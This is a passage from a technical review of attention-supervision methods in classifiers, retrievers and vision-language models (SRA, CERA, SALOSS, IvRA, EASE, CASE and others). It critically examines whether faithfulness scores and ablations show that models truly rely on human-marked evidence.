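More accurate highlights give readers a better account of what the classifier relies on, which is useful even if training didn't change what it relies on. This is the best case for the papers that report more faithful attention, but it is not evidence that training made the model rely more on the rationale.

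Sufficiency can also be good for words that the model didn't need. A classifier that relies on the director's name may still predict the same label from "superb" alone. Sufficiency for "superb" would then be good, but comprehensiveness would be close to zero, because the classifier can still predict the label from the name when "superb" is removed. An improvement in sufficiency alone is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on the words being tested.

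### Human rationales for hate speech

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues introduced Supervised Rational Attention (SRA) in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*. SRA supervises one attention head in the ninth of BERT's twelve layers. The attention loss, weighted by $\lambda = 10$, is the mean squared error between the CLS token's attention and the rationale mask. It applies only to offensive or hateful posts that have a rationale. They tested SRA on HateXplain and on 7,000 Instagram comments in Brazilian Portuguese, with five random seeds.

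The SRA paper reports 2.4 times better explainability, which here means plausibility. The figure compares IoU F1 scores on HateXplain, where SRA scored 0.539 and the best earlier system, a recurrent network with supervised attention, scored 0.222. IoU F1 counts a match when the highlighted words and the human rationale overlap by more than half.

IoU F1 depends on the cut-off that separates highlighted words from the rest. The results differ under AUPRC, which is calculated across all cut-offs. In the table, "earlier supervised BERT" is the model that Mathew and colleagues trained on the same rationales.

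| Model | Explanation scored | IoU F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | Attention | 0.130 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| Ordinary BERT | LIME | 0.118 | 0.747 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| Earlier supervised BERT | Attention | 0.120 | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| Earlier supervised BERT | LIME | 0.112 | 0.722 | 0.500 | 0.004 |
| SRA | Attention | 0.539 | 0.753 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

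SRA's AUPRC is slightly below that of ordinary BERT's attention. Its sufficiency is better, and the small negative value means that the model is about as confident with the highlighted words alone as with the whole post. But its comprehensiveness is slightly worse, so removing the highlighted words lowers confidence no more than removing the words ordinary BERT attends to. Eilertsen and colleagues conclude that the model also uses the wider context.

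The Portuguese results show the same pattern. SRA's sufficiency was −0.036, but its comprehensiveness was 0.454, about half the 0.909 that LIME achieved on an ordinary version of the same model.

The rows for the earlier supervised BERT are useful because they include LIME, which the attention loss did not train. Supervision raised LIME's comprehensiveness from 0.436 to 0.500, so the model may have come to depend more on a few words. Those words don't seem to be the ones people marked, since LIME's AUPRC fell from 0.747 to 0.722. There are no LIME scores for SRA.

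SRA supervises one head and leaves the other 143 unconstrained, and three more layers follow the supervised one. Whichever of that layer's twelve heads the researchers trained, IoU F1 was between 0.528 and 0.551 and accuracy hardly varied. If any of these heads can learn to copy the rationale with so little loss of accuracy, the classifier probably doesn't need that head for much else.

One of the paper's examples supports this. In a friendly post containing a reclaimed slur, SRA put 99% of the head's attention on the slur and still correctly classified the post as normal. The paper presents this as attention to a relevant word, but the slur is an odd explanation for that classification because it is the strongest evidence in the post for the opposite label.

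The fairness scores also need a baseline without attention supervision. One score measures how well a model ranks toxic posts that mention an identity group above normal posts that don't. SRA scored 0.835 and ordinary BERT scored 0.757, but in the paper's own test of different $\lambda$ values, the score was already 0.817 with no attention supervision ($\lambda = 0$). Another score compares toxic and normal posts that both mention a group. SRA did worse than ordinary BERT on this score (0.714 against 0.762), but again $\lambda$ made almost no difference in English. In Portuguese, this second score fell from 0.920 at $\lambda = 0.05$ to 0.869 at $\lambda = 20$.

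The same test could have shown more about faithfulness. IoU F1 rose from 0.019 at $\lambda = 0$ to 0.572 at $\lambda = 100$, but Eilertsen and colleagues don't report sufficiency or comprehensiveness for the $\lambda = 0$ model, and they didn't train a model on random words.

### Evidence from clinical trials

In *Beyond Topical Similarity*, Vargas, Valem and colleagues (2026) apply attention supervision to a retriever, a model that finds passages relevant to a query. Their retriever, CERA, searches clinical trial reports for the passage that says whether a treatment worked. It turns the query and each passage into vectors and ranks the passages by cosine similarity.

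The main loss penalizes the model unless the right passage is more similar to the query than a wrong passage from the same report, by a margin of at least 0.2. The wrong passages are the five that a sentiment tool rates as most subjective. A second loss, a KL divergence, moves the CLS token's attention in the last layer towards a target based on the evidence that experts marked. In this target, nouns and verbs in the evidence get full weight, "the" gets 0.2 and punctuation gets zero.

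| Retriever | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Right passage ranked first (recall) | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, the starting model | 0.427 | 0.173 | 0.021 | 0.106 |
| CERA, no attention loss | 0.207 | 0.106 | 0.202 | 0.430 |
| CERA, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.125 | 0.117 | 0.190 | 0.417 |
| CERA, $\lambda = 0.05$ | 0.094 | 0.111 | 0.175 | 0.393 |

Vargas and colleagues emphasise that sufficiency, where lower is better, fell from 0.207 to 0.094, but comprehensiveness hardly changed. The stronger attention loss also made the retriever rank the right passage first less often, a relative drop of 13%, although it found nearly as many of the right passages within the top 50. The smaller $\lambda$ seems the better choice, since it gave most of the improvement in sufficiency with less than half of the loss in recall. All of these results come from one random seed.

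The first two rows give reason to be cautious about the measure, because ordinary retrieval training, with no attention loss, also halved sufficiency. Similarity scores have no fixed scale, so training may have compressed their range. Halving every similarity would halve both faithfulness scores without changing the ranking of passages. This could explain much of the drop in both scores from the first row to the second. It can't fully explain the later rows, because comprehensiveness didn't fall with sufficiency there.

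Better highlighting doesn't explain those rows well either. Vargas and colleagues don't say how they chose the words to score, but agreement between those words and the experts' marks barely changed (token F1 rose from 0.524 to 0.528). The loss as printed could not have moved attention much, because it puts the attention weights through another softmax first. For a passage of 128 tokens with 20 marked equally, uniform attention gives a loss of 1.86, and putting all the attention on the marked tokens gives 1.81. After weighting by $\lambda = 0.05$, the difference is only 0.002. Either the code normalises attention differently, or a very weak training signal had surprisingly large effects on retrieval and sufficiency. Vargas and colleagues also didn't train a control on random words.

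### Word salience in place of human marks

Attention targets don't have to come from people. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Enjoy the Salience*, compute them with TextRank, an algorithm that extracts keywords from a text without knowing its label. TextRank links words that occur within a few words of each other, then repeatedly updates each word's score:

$$\sigma_i = (1 - d) + d \sum_{j \text{ linked to } i} \frac{\sigma_j}{\text{number of links of } j}, \qquad d = 0.85$$

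Each word shares its score equally among its neighbours, so a word with many neighbours scores high. If "acting" is linked to both "superb" and "convincing", and those two have no other links, the scores settle at 1.46 for "acting" and 0.77 for each of the others. The auxiliary loss, SALOSS, is the KL divergence from CLS's last-layer attention to these scores, scaled to sum to 1. Chrysostomou and Aletras hoped it would stop the model from neglecting informative words.

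Their main test adapts Serrano and Smith's. It removes words in order of importance, 5% of the text at a time, until the predicted class changes. They scored the trained attention and three methods that the loss did not train directly. One of these, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one and does not directly use attention weights. The table shows the average fraction of the text removed, so lower is better.

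| Dataset | Random order | Attention, ordinary | Attention, SALOSS | Integrated gradients, ordinary | Integrated gradients, SALOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews) | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| AG News | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| MultiRC | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| SemEval (tweets) | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

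Scores improved in 19 of the 20 combinations of dataset and method. Scores for integrated gradients improved on every dataset, which is the best evidence in any of these papers that training changed the model itself and not just its attention.

The change may have little to do with the target words, though. A prediction of 0.60 flips after fewer removals than a prediction of 0.99, whatever order the words are removed in, so a less confident model scores better under every method. Removing words in random order from both models' inputs would reveal this, but Chrysostomou and Aletras give only one random-order score per dataset. If the random score fell by 0.06 after SALOSS training, that would cancel the average gain for integrated gradients.

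Their appendix contains something close to a control, although it doesn't include training on random words. They repeated the training with two other word scores, TF-IDF (which favours words that are frequent in a text but rare elsewhere) and chi-squared (which favours words associated with particular labels). On AG News, integrated gradients scored 0.56 with both, about the same as with TextRank. On SST, both scored 0.58, slightly better than TextRank's 0.61 (lower is better). On these two datasets, three quite different targets produced a similar improvement over the ordinary model. The target did matter on Evidence Inference, where TextRank scored 0.33, TF-IDF scored 0.40, and chi-squared scored 0.48, the last of which was worse than no supervision.

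Chrysostomou and Aletras also tested separately whether the improvement came partly from attention selecting better words. They extracted the 20% of words with the highest attention (10% for Evidence Inference) and trained a new classifier on those words alone. On SST, its F1 was 0.83 with words from the ordinary model, 0.87 with words from the SALOSS model and 0.82 with words from a model whose attention target was the same for every word. SemEval showed a similar gain, and the other three datasets showed none. SALOSS therefore made the words with the most attention more informative on two datasets, and the result with the uniform target shows that the gain came from the TextRank scores. Because the new classifier learns from scratch, this test doesn't show whether the original model relied on those words.

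### Training on the faithfulness scores themselves

Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2024), in *IvRA*, don't give attention a target at all. They combine the attention from every layer and head into one score per word, with trainable coefficients, and then train the system to do well on sufficiency or comprehensiveness. With CE as the cross-entropy for the predicted label and $r$ as the highest-scoring words, their comprehensiveness loss simplifies to

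$$L_{\text{comp}} = \max\left(0,\ \mu + \text{CE}(x) - \text{CE}(x \setminus r)\right), \qquad \mu = 1$$

Suppose a model outputs 0.90 for our review and 0.88 for the same review without the highlighted words. The cross-entropies are 0.105 and 0.128, so the loss is 0.98. If the second output were 0.35, its cross-entropy would be 1.05 and the loss would be 0.06.

The model can reduce this loss by highlighting words it relies on, as intended, or by keeping its highlights and learning to output a low probability whenever words are missing. The loss as printed favours the second route because it selects the top words with a hard cut-off, which passes no gradient back to the attention scores. Unless the code works around this, the gradient can only change how the model responds to text with words removed.

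Hsia and colleagues found that an ordinary BERT classifier kept an average confidence of 77.7% in its label on film reviews after they had removed the explanation, which leaves plenty of room for confidence to fall. Their rigged system lowered that figure with a separate detector for cut texts, but a single network trained on $L_{\text{comp}}$ could learn both to classify reviews and to detect cuts. The problem is that $L_{\text{comp}}$ rewards the model for losing confidence in its prediction on cut texts. Hase and colleagues also trained on cut texts, to make deletion tests fairer, but they taught the model to predict the correct label from what was left.

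The scores improved a great deal. With the ELECTRA language model on film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.115 for ordinary attention, 0.148 for integrated gradients and 0.323 for IvRA. On natural language inference, it was 0.427 for IvRA and 0.179 for LIME, the best of the standard methods. Models trained for sufficiency, where lower is better, scored 0.040 on film reviews, compared with 0.130 for last-layer attention.

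Training for comprehensiveness also lowered accuracy on film reviews from 95.4% to 93.1%, so it changed the classifier, not only how IvRA combines attention into scores. The highlighted words don't seem to have become more sensible. On another set of film reviews, the comprehensiveness-trained model's attention matched human rationales with an AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.61 for ordinary last-layer attention and 0.68 for ordinary attention averaged over all layers.

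Xie and colleagues scored only the explanation they had trained. They didn't apply LIME or integrated gradients to the trained models, or test them with random words deleted from the input. Random deletion would be the simplest way to check whether a model has learned to react to any missing words, because such a model would do well on random explanations too. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that existing interpretability metrics may not capture everything that matters.

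### Comparing one model with another

Comparing two models by sufficiency or comprehensiveness raises a further problem, which *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates with two linear models. Each model has four inputs, all equal to 1, and outputs 1.0. The inputs contribute 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model, and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. These contributions are perfect explanations by construction.

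The comprehensiveness score is the average drop in output as the inputs are removed one at a time, largest contribution first. For the first model, the drops are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. For the second, they average 0.90. The second model scores better only because it concentrates on fewer inputs. Its sufficiency score is also better, at 0.35 against 0.50 (lower is better). Attention supervision may well make a model concentrate on fewer words, and its scores would then improve even if its explanations were no more accurate than before.

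Real models differ even more. On one dataset, the highest comprehensiveness any explanation could reach averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. Edin and colleagues therefore search for the best and worst removal orders for each text and model, and rescale the score so that the best order scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Both linear models then score 1 for comprehensiveness. With real classifiers, rescaling can change which model appears to have the more faithful explanations.

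Rescaling helps show whether attention explains the supervised model better than it explained the ordinary one. To test whether the supervised model relies more on the human rationale, a researcher would remove the same words from the same texts for both models, using the rationale in one run and an equal number of random words in another. If removing the rationale causes a drop of 0.30 in the ordinary model and 0.45 in the supervised one, while the drop for random words stays at 0.10, the supervised model probably relies more on the rationale. If the drop for random words also rises by 0.15, the supervised model is just more sensitive to missing words. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) uses a similar comparison with random explanations to judge the metrics themselves. Repeating the test on a model trained to attend to random words would show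 whether the content of the rationale caused the increase.

| Method | Was the scored explanation the trained one? | Other attribution methods on the trained model? | Control for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRA | Yes | No | None |
| CERA | Not stated | No | None |
| SALOSS | Yes, plus three others | Yes | Uniform target, for extracted words only |
| IvRA | Yes | No | None |

None of the four papers makes the fixed-word comparison. For SRA and CERA, the scores support only the claim that the selected words come closer to being sufficient for the output. IvRA shows that training can raise a faithfulness score, so that score is a poor test of IvRA. SALOSS has the strongest case for having changed what a model depends on, but its targets came from an algorithm that does not use the labels, so any such change would not be greater reliance on what people consider the reason.

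## Does attention supervision work in generative and multimodal models?

A generative model, unlike a classifier, computes new attention weights for every token it writes. For a 200-token response, a model with 36 layers and 32 heads per layer computes about 230,000 sets of weights, so researchers have to choose which tokens to supervise as well as which layers and heads.

A correct answer can also come from the wrong evidence. Suppose someone gives a model a street photo and asks what colour the bus is. The model may write "red" because the photo contains a red bus, or because "red" often goes with "bus" in its training text. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers gives the same reward in both cases.

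In *Attend to Evidence*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two cases in vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Their method, EASE, adds an attention loss to reinforcement learning. They removed the same evidence from a model trained with the loss and one trained without it, which is close to the comparison that SRA, CERA, SALOSS and IvRA lacked.

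### How EASE works

A vision-language model cuts an image into patches and represents them as *visual tokens*, which it attends to much as it attends to words. EASE uses boxes around the parts of the image that justify the answer in place of a rationale. Hu and colleagues paid about $48 in API fees to have four other AI models propose and check boxes for about 128,000 questions. Three students then checked a sample of 1,586 boxes and judged 95.3% valid.

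EASE turns each box into a bell-shaped (Gaussian) target that is highest in the middle. Its standard deviation is a quarter of the box's width in one direction and a quarter of its height in the other. With $K$ boxes, $n$ visual tokens and $G_k$ as the bell over box $k$, the target for visual token $v$ is

$$T(v) = 0.9 \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} G_k(v) + 0.1 \cdot \frac{1}{n}$$

Every box gets an equal share of the target, regardless of size. A single box that covers 4% of the image contains about 82% of the target.

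EASE applies the loss to one layer two thirds of the way up the network, which would be layer 24 of 36. For each response token $t$, it rescales every head's attention to sum to 1 within the image, then averages the heads to get $a_t$. The loss is $\text{KL}(a_t \,\|\, T)$, averaged over up to 64 response tokens and weighted by 0.001 in the total loss. This KL direction is the reverse of the usual one, so the loss mainly penalises attention outside the boxes.

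The uniform part of the target limits that penalty. If all the attention in an image with 1,000 visual tokens falls on one token two box-widths from the centre of the evidence, the loss is 9.2. Without the uniform part, it would be about 35.

Because of the rescaling, the loss does not directly control how much attention the image gets overall. A model could give the image 1% of its attention, all of it near the middle of the box, and answer mostly from the question. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The target is also the same for every token in a response, so when the model writes "the left cup is taller", the loss pulls its attention towards both cups equally, even at the word "left".

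EASE applies the loss only to responses with the correct answer, which were 47.4% of those sampled in training. Some of these are lucky guesses, and for those the loss pulls the model's attention towards evidence it may have ignored. After training, the model receives only the image and the question, without the boxes.

### Gains and ablations

Hu and colleagues compared EASE with DAPO, a later variant of the GRPO algorithm, using the same questions and rewards. The table shows average scores over 11 benchmarks.

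| Model | Before reinforcement learning | DAPO | EASE | Gain over DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.8 | 70.5 | 73.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 68.1 | 75.7 | 78.8 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.4 | 78.4 | 80.9 | 2.5 |

EASE scored higher than DAPO on all 11 benchmarks with all three models. The paper doesn't report variation across random seeds, but chance is unlikely to explain the same result in three separate pairs of runs.

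The ablations use Qwen3-VL-4B and three of the benchmarks. They cover fine visual detail, hallucination (statements that the image doesn't support) and school-level problems.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| EASE | 81.8 |
| Boxes moved slightly in half the examples | 81.2 |
| KL divergence in the other direction | 81.0 |
| Layer halfway up | 80.4 |
| No uniform part in the target | 79.8 |
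| **DAPO (no attention loss)** | **79.6** |
| Hard-edged boxes | 79.3 |
| Layer a quarter of the way up | 78.6 |
| Loss on wrong answers too | 78.4 |
| Final layer | 78.1 |
| Boxes moved off the evidence | 76.3 |
| Boxes placed at random | 76.2 |

The last two rows matter most. Training with random boxes scored 3.4 points lower than training with no attention loss, so the location of the boxes clearly matters, and EASE's gain can't come just from adding a second loss. In Herrewijnen and colleagues' small text classifiers, by contrast, supervising random tokens often helped nearly as much as supervising the right ones.

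The rest of the table suggests that the method is sensitive to design choices. EASE beats DAPO by 2.2 points on these benchmarks, and any of several reasonable alternatives would have erased that gain. Supervising the final layer, which Stacey and colleagues found best for BERT, did worse than no supervision. Hu and colleagues suspect that attention in the final layer serves more to choose the next word than to find evidence. If they chose the default settings using these same benchmarks, some of the 2.2 points may reflect that choice.

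It's less clear why the loss should skip wrong responses. Hu and colleagues argue that they give misleading examples of how to use the evidence. But the boxes mark the right region even when the response is wrong, and EASE averages the loss over the responses it applies to, so including wrong ones wouldn't just make it stronger. Perhaps pulling attention towards the evidence does harm once the written reasoning has gone wrong.

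### Hiding the evidence

To test whether EASE's answers depend more on the evidence, Hu and colleagues masked the evidence in the images for 1,000 held-out questions. As a control, they masked another region of the same size and shape. In a separate test, they left the image unchanged and, in the supervised layer, moved the response's attention from the evidence to the other visual tokens. The control removed an equal amount of attention from other regions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

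| Test | Model | Original | Evidence removed | Control | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking the image | DAPO | 79.0 | 19.6 | 73.4 | 12.8 |
| | EASE | 82.3 | 10.9 | 76.1 | 12.5 |
| Suppressing attention | DAPO | 79.0 | 74.8 | 77.6 | |
| | EASE | 82.3 | 74.4 | 80.5 | |

Masking the evidence lowered DAPO's accuracy by 59.4 points and EASE's by 71.4. Masking the control region lowered them by 5.6 and 6.2, so EASE isn't just more sensitive to damaged images. The 8.7-point difference between the two models after masking is far too large to come from the choice of questions. This is good evidence, without relying on any attribution method, that EASE's answers depend more on the marked regions.

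The ordinary model already depended heavily on the evidence, though. With the evidence masked, DAPO still scored 6.8 points above its accuracy with no image, while EASE scored slightly below that level. DAPO was apparently getting some correct answers from the rest of the image. If it used background shortcuts, losing them is an improvement, but it may also have used legitimate clues that the boxes missed. Examining the questions that only DAPO still answered correctly would help distinguish shortcuts from legitimate clues.

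The attention test has a much smaller effect. Removing attention to the evidence lowered accuracy by 7.9 points for EASE and 4.2 for DAPO. Part of that difference comes from the test itself, because EASE's training put more attention on the evidence in this layer, so the test removed more. EASE still answered 74.4% of questions correctly, compared with 10.9% when the evidence was missing from the image. The model relies heavily on the evidence, but most of the information must reach the answer through other layers, or through visual tokens outside the box that already contain some of it, rather than through the supervised attention.

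Hu and colleagues didn't run these tests on the model trained with random boxes. Testing it would be the most useful addition, because it would show whether the extra reliance comes from the content of the boxes, as the extra accuracy seems to. Each row also comes from a single training run, and the held-out boxes come from the same annotation process as the training boxes.

They also asked GPT-5.4-mini to compare the two models' written reasoning on questions that both had answered correctly. It preferred EASE's in 83.3% of cases and DAPO's in 5.2%, but a judge that reads the reasoning can assess only its plausibility. Attending to the right place also doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. In one geometry problem, EASE's model attended to the relevant lines and correctly worked out an angle of 54°, then wrongly took the angle in the question to be 54° as well.

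### Selecting documents

Systems that retrieve documents often give a model far more text than it needs. *AttnComp* (Luo, Cao and Luo, 2025) trains attention to discard most of it before another model writes the answer. The compressor has one trained attention layer on top of the first 13 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which are frozen. It takes an instruction, 100 documents and the question as input, then adds up the attention from the question to the instruction and to each document.

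These scores sum to 1. The compressor starts with the instruction's score and adds documents in descending order until the total reaches 0.95. If the instruction scores 0.30 and three documents score 0.40, 0.27 and 0.03, it keeps the first two documents and deletes the third. When no document is relevant, the training loss moves attention to the instruction, so the compressor can delete every document.

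The labels come from the model's own attention. An untrained compressor selected documents three times, with the documents in a different order each time, and any document it kept every time counted as relevant. Luo and colleagues accepted these labels only if a language model could answer the question correctly from the selected documents. This check is imperfect because labels can pass even when the language model doesn't need the selected documents to answer, which is the problem that motivated EASE. With no documents, the language model answered 23.6% of test questions from HotpotQA, the source of the training questions.

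Average accuracy over five question-answering datasets was 42.3% with either all 100 documents or the untrained compressor, and 44.2% with the trained compressor. Both compressors cut the text to about a seventeenth of its length. Training helped most on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where accuracy rose from 32.4% to 38.1%, but it lowered accuracy on Natural Questions from 54.8% to 53.0%. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote the answers instead of Llama, average accuracy was 43.4% with or without compression. The method's effect on accuracy is therefore small and depends on the model that writes the answers.

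The choice of layer mattered here too. Without training, a compressor built on 15 layers reached 40.9% accuracy, compared with 12.4% for 7 layers and 26.2% for 23. Along with EASE's ablations, this suggests that attention somewhere in the middle of a generative model is the most useful for locating evidence.

Deleting documents guarantees that they can't affect the answer, because the answering model never receives them. Attention supervision doesn't guarantee this, and words that ESA-DGR removes can still affect the answer. The answer may not depend on the remaining documents, though, and Luo and colleagues didn't delete them to check.

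### Aligning layers by reward

*OISD* (Liu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) trains models on maths problems with GRPO, without evidence labels, and makes an early layer, usually layer 6, imitate the final layer. One loss measures the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the final layer's next-token probabilities and those obtained by passing the early layer's hidden state through the model's output layer. Another measures the JSD between the two layers' attention weights, head by head. Gradients from both losses flow only through the early layer's side of the comparison.

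OISD multiplies each JSD by the response's *advantage*, which is positive if its reward is above average for that question and negative if it is below. Training therefore pulls layer 6 towards the final layer after a good response and pushes it away after a bad one. JSD is a sensible choice because it is bounded. With KL divergence, which is unbounded, a negative advantage would let training lower the loss without limit by pushing the layers further apart.

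On four maths benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 55.1% with ordinary GRPO. The average rose to 61.7% with aligned predictions, 63.1% with aligned attention, and 64.8% with both. Two more runs with different seeds averaged 64.0% and 64.5%, so the gain for this model is much larger than the variation between seeds. Qwen3-8B gained less, rising from 64.2% to 66.7%.

Liu and colleagues describe the attention loss as transferring "evidence-routing behavior", but the loss doesn't identify which parts of a problem justify the answer. If the final layer attends to an irrelevant number and the answer is still right, the loss trains layer 6 to attend to that number too. Matching heads by position is also odd, because the fifth head in one layer has no particular connection to the fifth head in another.

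The choice of layer gives another reason to doubt that better use of evidence explains the gain. Aligning layer 35 gave an average of 65.3%, about as good as aligning layer 6, even though layer 35 is the second-to-last layer. Liu and colleagues didn't try a mismatched target or change the evidence in a problem, so their results support only a claim about accuracy.

### Preference tuning with altered images

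In *ADAPT*, Yao, Fu and colleagues (2026) try to reduce hallucinations in what vision-language models write about images. They found that attention to the image falls by more than 40% as the model writes, while hallucinations become more common. ADAPT therefore records attention during the first five tokens and combines it into a map called the anchor. It uses the anchor to highlight part of the image, and later corrects the model's attention whenever a score based on the anchor falls too low. Yao and colleagues call the correction "attention-supervised inference", but it involves no training.

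The training stage uses preference tuning, which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. Let $\Delta$ be how much the log-probability of a response has risen since tuning began, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a scaling factor. ADAPT's loss is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta(\text{accurate response} \mid \text{highlighted image}) - \Delta(\text{hallucinated response} \mid \text{noise})\big]\Big)$$

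The loss has no attention term. More worryingly, it pairs the hallucinated response only with an image of noise, so it never directly penalises that response to the real image. A model could lower the loss by becoming less confident about any text that follows noise.

Some of the benefit does carry over to real images. On the AMBER benchmark, 36.4% of LLaVA-v1.5-7B's responses contained hallucinations. Ordinary preference tuning reduced this to 34.5%, ADAPT's version to 25.0%, and highlighting the image to 18.7%. The complete system reached 15.2%, compared with 16.7% without the tuning stage, so most of the improvement for this model needed no training. Tuning mattered more for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose rate fell from 21.9% to 19.5% without tuning and to 13.1% with it.

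The anchor's accuracy depends on the attention it comes from. In a test of locating the object that a phrase describes, the anchor identified the right box 50.3% of the time, compared with 32.6% for the original model's attention. ADAPT will therefore sometimes keep attention on the wrong object. Yao and colleagues measure whether responses agree with the image, but they don't mask the relevant objects to test whether the responses depend on those objects.

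### Blocking a route instead of discouraging it

An attention loss trains a model to attend less to certain tokens, but does not guarantee this on new inputs. An *attention mask* prevents the model from attending to chosen tokens on any input. It sets their attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their attention weights exactly zero because $e^{-\infty} = 0$.

A model can write a sensible chain of thought, the reasoning before its answer, and still take the answer straight from the question. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) blocks attention from the answer to the question in every layer and head. The reasoning can still attend to the question, and in multiple-choice tasks the answer options stay visible.

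CASE also fine-tunes the model beforehand to answer from the reasoning. Some training examples contain false reasoning and the wrong answer that follows from it. Others keep the correct reasoning but remove the question or add a misleading hint. The loss for all these examples covers only the answer, so the model doesn't learn to write the false reasoning.

Wang and colleagues tested the training and the mask separately. These results are for Llama-3.1-8B on 500 school science questions from ARC-Easy.

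| Version | Accuracy | Answers that change when dots replace the reasoning | Answers that change when only the question changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 92.2% | 4.2% | 35.8% |
| Training only | 94.6% | 7.8% | 23.0% |
| Mask only | 93.4% | 61.0% | 1.8% |
| Both | 94.4% | 63.6% | 0.2% |

Training shifted reliance a little, while the mask had a large effect. However, the results in the third column partly follow from the mask's design. When dots replace the reasoning and the mask blocks the question, the answer can attend to little except the dots and the options. Random guessing among four options would change the answer 75% of the time.

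The last column is more informative because the question can still reach the answer indirectly. The reasoning tokens attend to the question, so their hidden states may contain information that the written words don't. Wang and colleagues say that the mask doesn't remove this information. The "great?" example has the same weakness, since attention to the word also carried information from the punctuation. The 0.2% figure suggests that little information reaches the answer this way on ARC-Easy.

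A stricter version of CASE casts doubt on that figure. It deletes the question once the reasoning is complete and reprocesses the reasoning without it, which should also remove the hidden information. Yet 20.2% of its answers still changed when the question changed. The deleted question can't influence the answer, so something else must affect this measure, perhaps random sampling or changes to the answer options.

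The mask also blocks information the model legitimately needs. For true-or-false questions, the answer has to refer to the claim in the question, so CASE hides only 80% of the question's tokens. Even then, changing the question while keeping the reasoning changed 48.0% of Llama's answers, compared with 22.6% after training alone. On the harder ARC-Challenge questions, the mask alone reduced the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 72.8% to 66.6%. Adding the training raised it to 74.8%, so a loss can prepare a model to work under a restriction that the loss alone couldn't enforce.

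CASE can use a fixed mask because the question is always in a known position. The location of the evidence in an image or a set of documents varies, and EASE has boxes only during training. To enforce reliance on evidence in the same way, a system first has to find the evidence, as AttnComp does, and a mistake at that stage removes information needed for the answer.

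## What can go wrong when attention is forced?

An attention loss can train a model to neglect a word that the answer needs, even though the word stays in the input. This report has already described other problems: tight limits on the loss made classifiers less accurate, models kept relying on words outside the rationale, and ESA-DGR's losses pulled the same parameters in opposite directions. Forcing attention can also go wrong when the rationale is a poor target, when heads are needed for other functions, or when people still use the trained attention to check the model.

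### Incomplete rationales

In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) tested human rationales by giving them to a trained BERT model in place of the full text. On MultiRC, where the model judges whether an answer to a question about a passage is true, BERT was right 68% of the time with the whole passage and 74% with only the sentences people had marked.

Despite that average gain, some answers got worse. BERT gave the wrong verdict from the rationale on 26% of questions. With the whole passage, it would have answered 27% of those correctly. So using rationales instead of whole passages made its verdict wrong on about 7% of all questions and corrected it on about 13%.

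Carton and colleagues found that removing marked words from the rationales at random lowered accuracy much more than adding the same number of irrelevant words. The rationales kept their advantage over the full passage until about 40% of their words were gone, but on FEVER and e-SNLI (SNLI with human rationales), they were useful only with more than 90% of their words intact.

One FEVER claim is that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The article mentions a deal to finance films with Warner Bros., then adds that Legendary has been a subsidiary of the Chinese conglomerate Wanda Group since 2016. The human rationale omits the part about Wanda, which is the best evidence against the claim. An attention loss with this target would push attention away from it. (Carton and colleagues' best model did select the Wanda sentence, but still judged that the article supported the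 claim.)

One remedy is to train only on the good rationales. Carton and colleagues tried this in a system where an extractor selects words from a text and a predictor classifies the text from those words. They gave the predictor the human rationale for each training text and, if it predicted the wrong label, left that rationale out of the extractor's loss. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Ordinary BERT | Extractor trained on all rationales, every word equal | Best version | Best version with selected rationales |
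|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 67.0 | 71.2 | 71.0 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 90.7 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| e-SNLI | 89.7 | 87.8 | 90.1 | 88.8 |

Selecting rationales made no real difference on MultiRC and lowered accuracy on the other two datasets. The extractor even got worse at finding the good rationales, with its F1 on them falling from 79.0 to 61.2 on FEVER. Carton and colleagues suspect that the extractor had too little training data left. The filter may also have removed good rationales, since a predictor can fail on one it hasn't yet learned to use.

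Changing the penalty worked better. The best version on MultiRC penalized a missed rationale word five times as heavily as a wrongly selected one. Across all the versions Carton and colleagues trained, heavier penalties for missed words were associated with gains of 1.7 points on MultiRC and 0.7 on FEVER, and no significant change on e-SNLI. Letting the predictor read the whole text, with the selected words tagged, also helped on MultiRC and FEVER, but they point out that the predictor may then not use the tagged words. Each best version was chosen from 72 models (36 for e-SNLI), so its score is probably slightly inflated.

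This system hides or tags words and doesn't train attention, so its numbers don't transfer directly. But the greater harm from missing words is a reason to prefer attention losses that allow some attention to unmarked words, such as order loss or a KL divergence with a smoothed target.

### Whose reasons?

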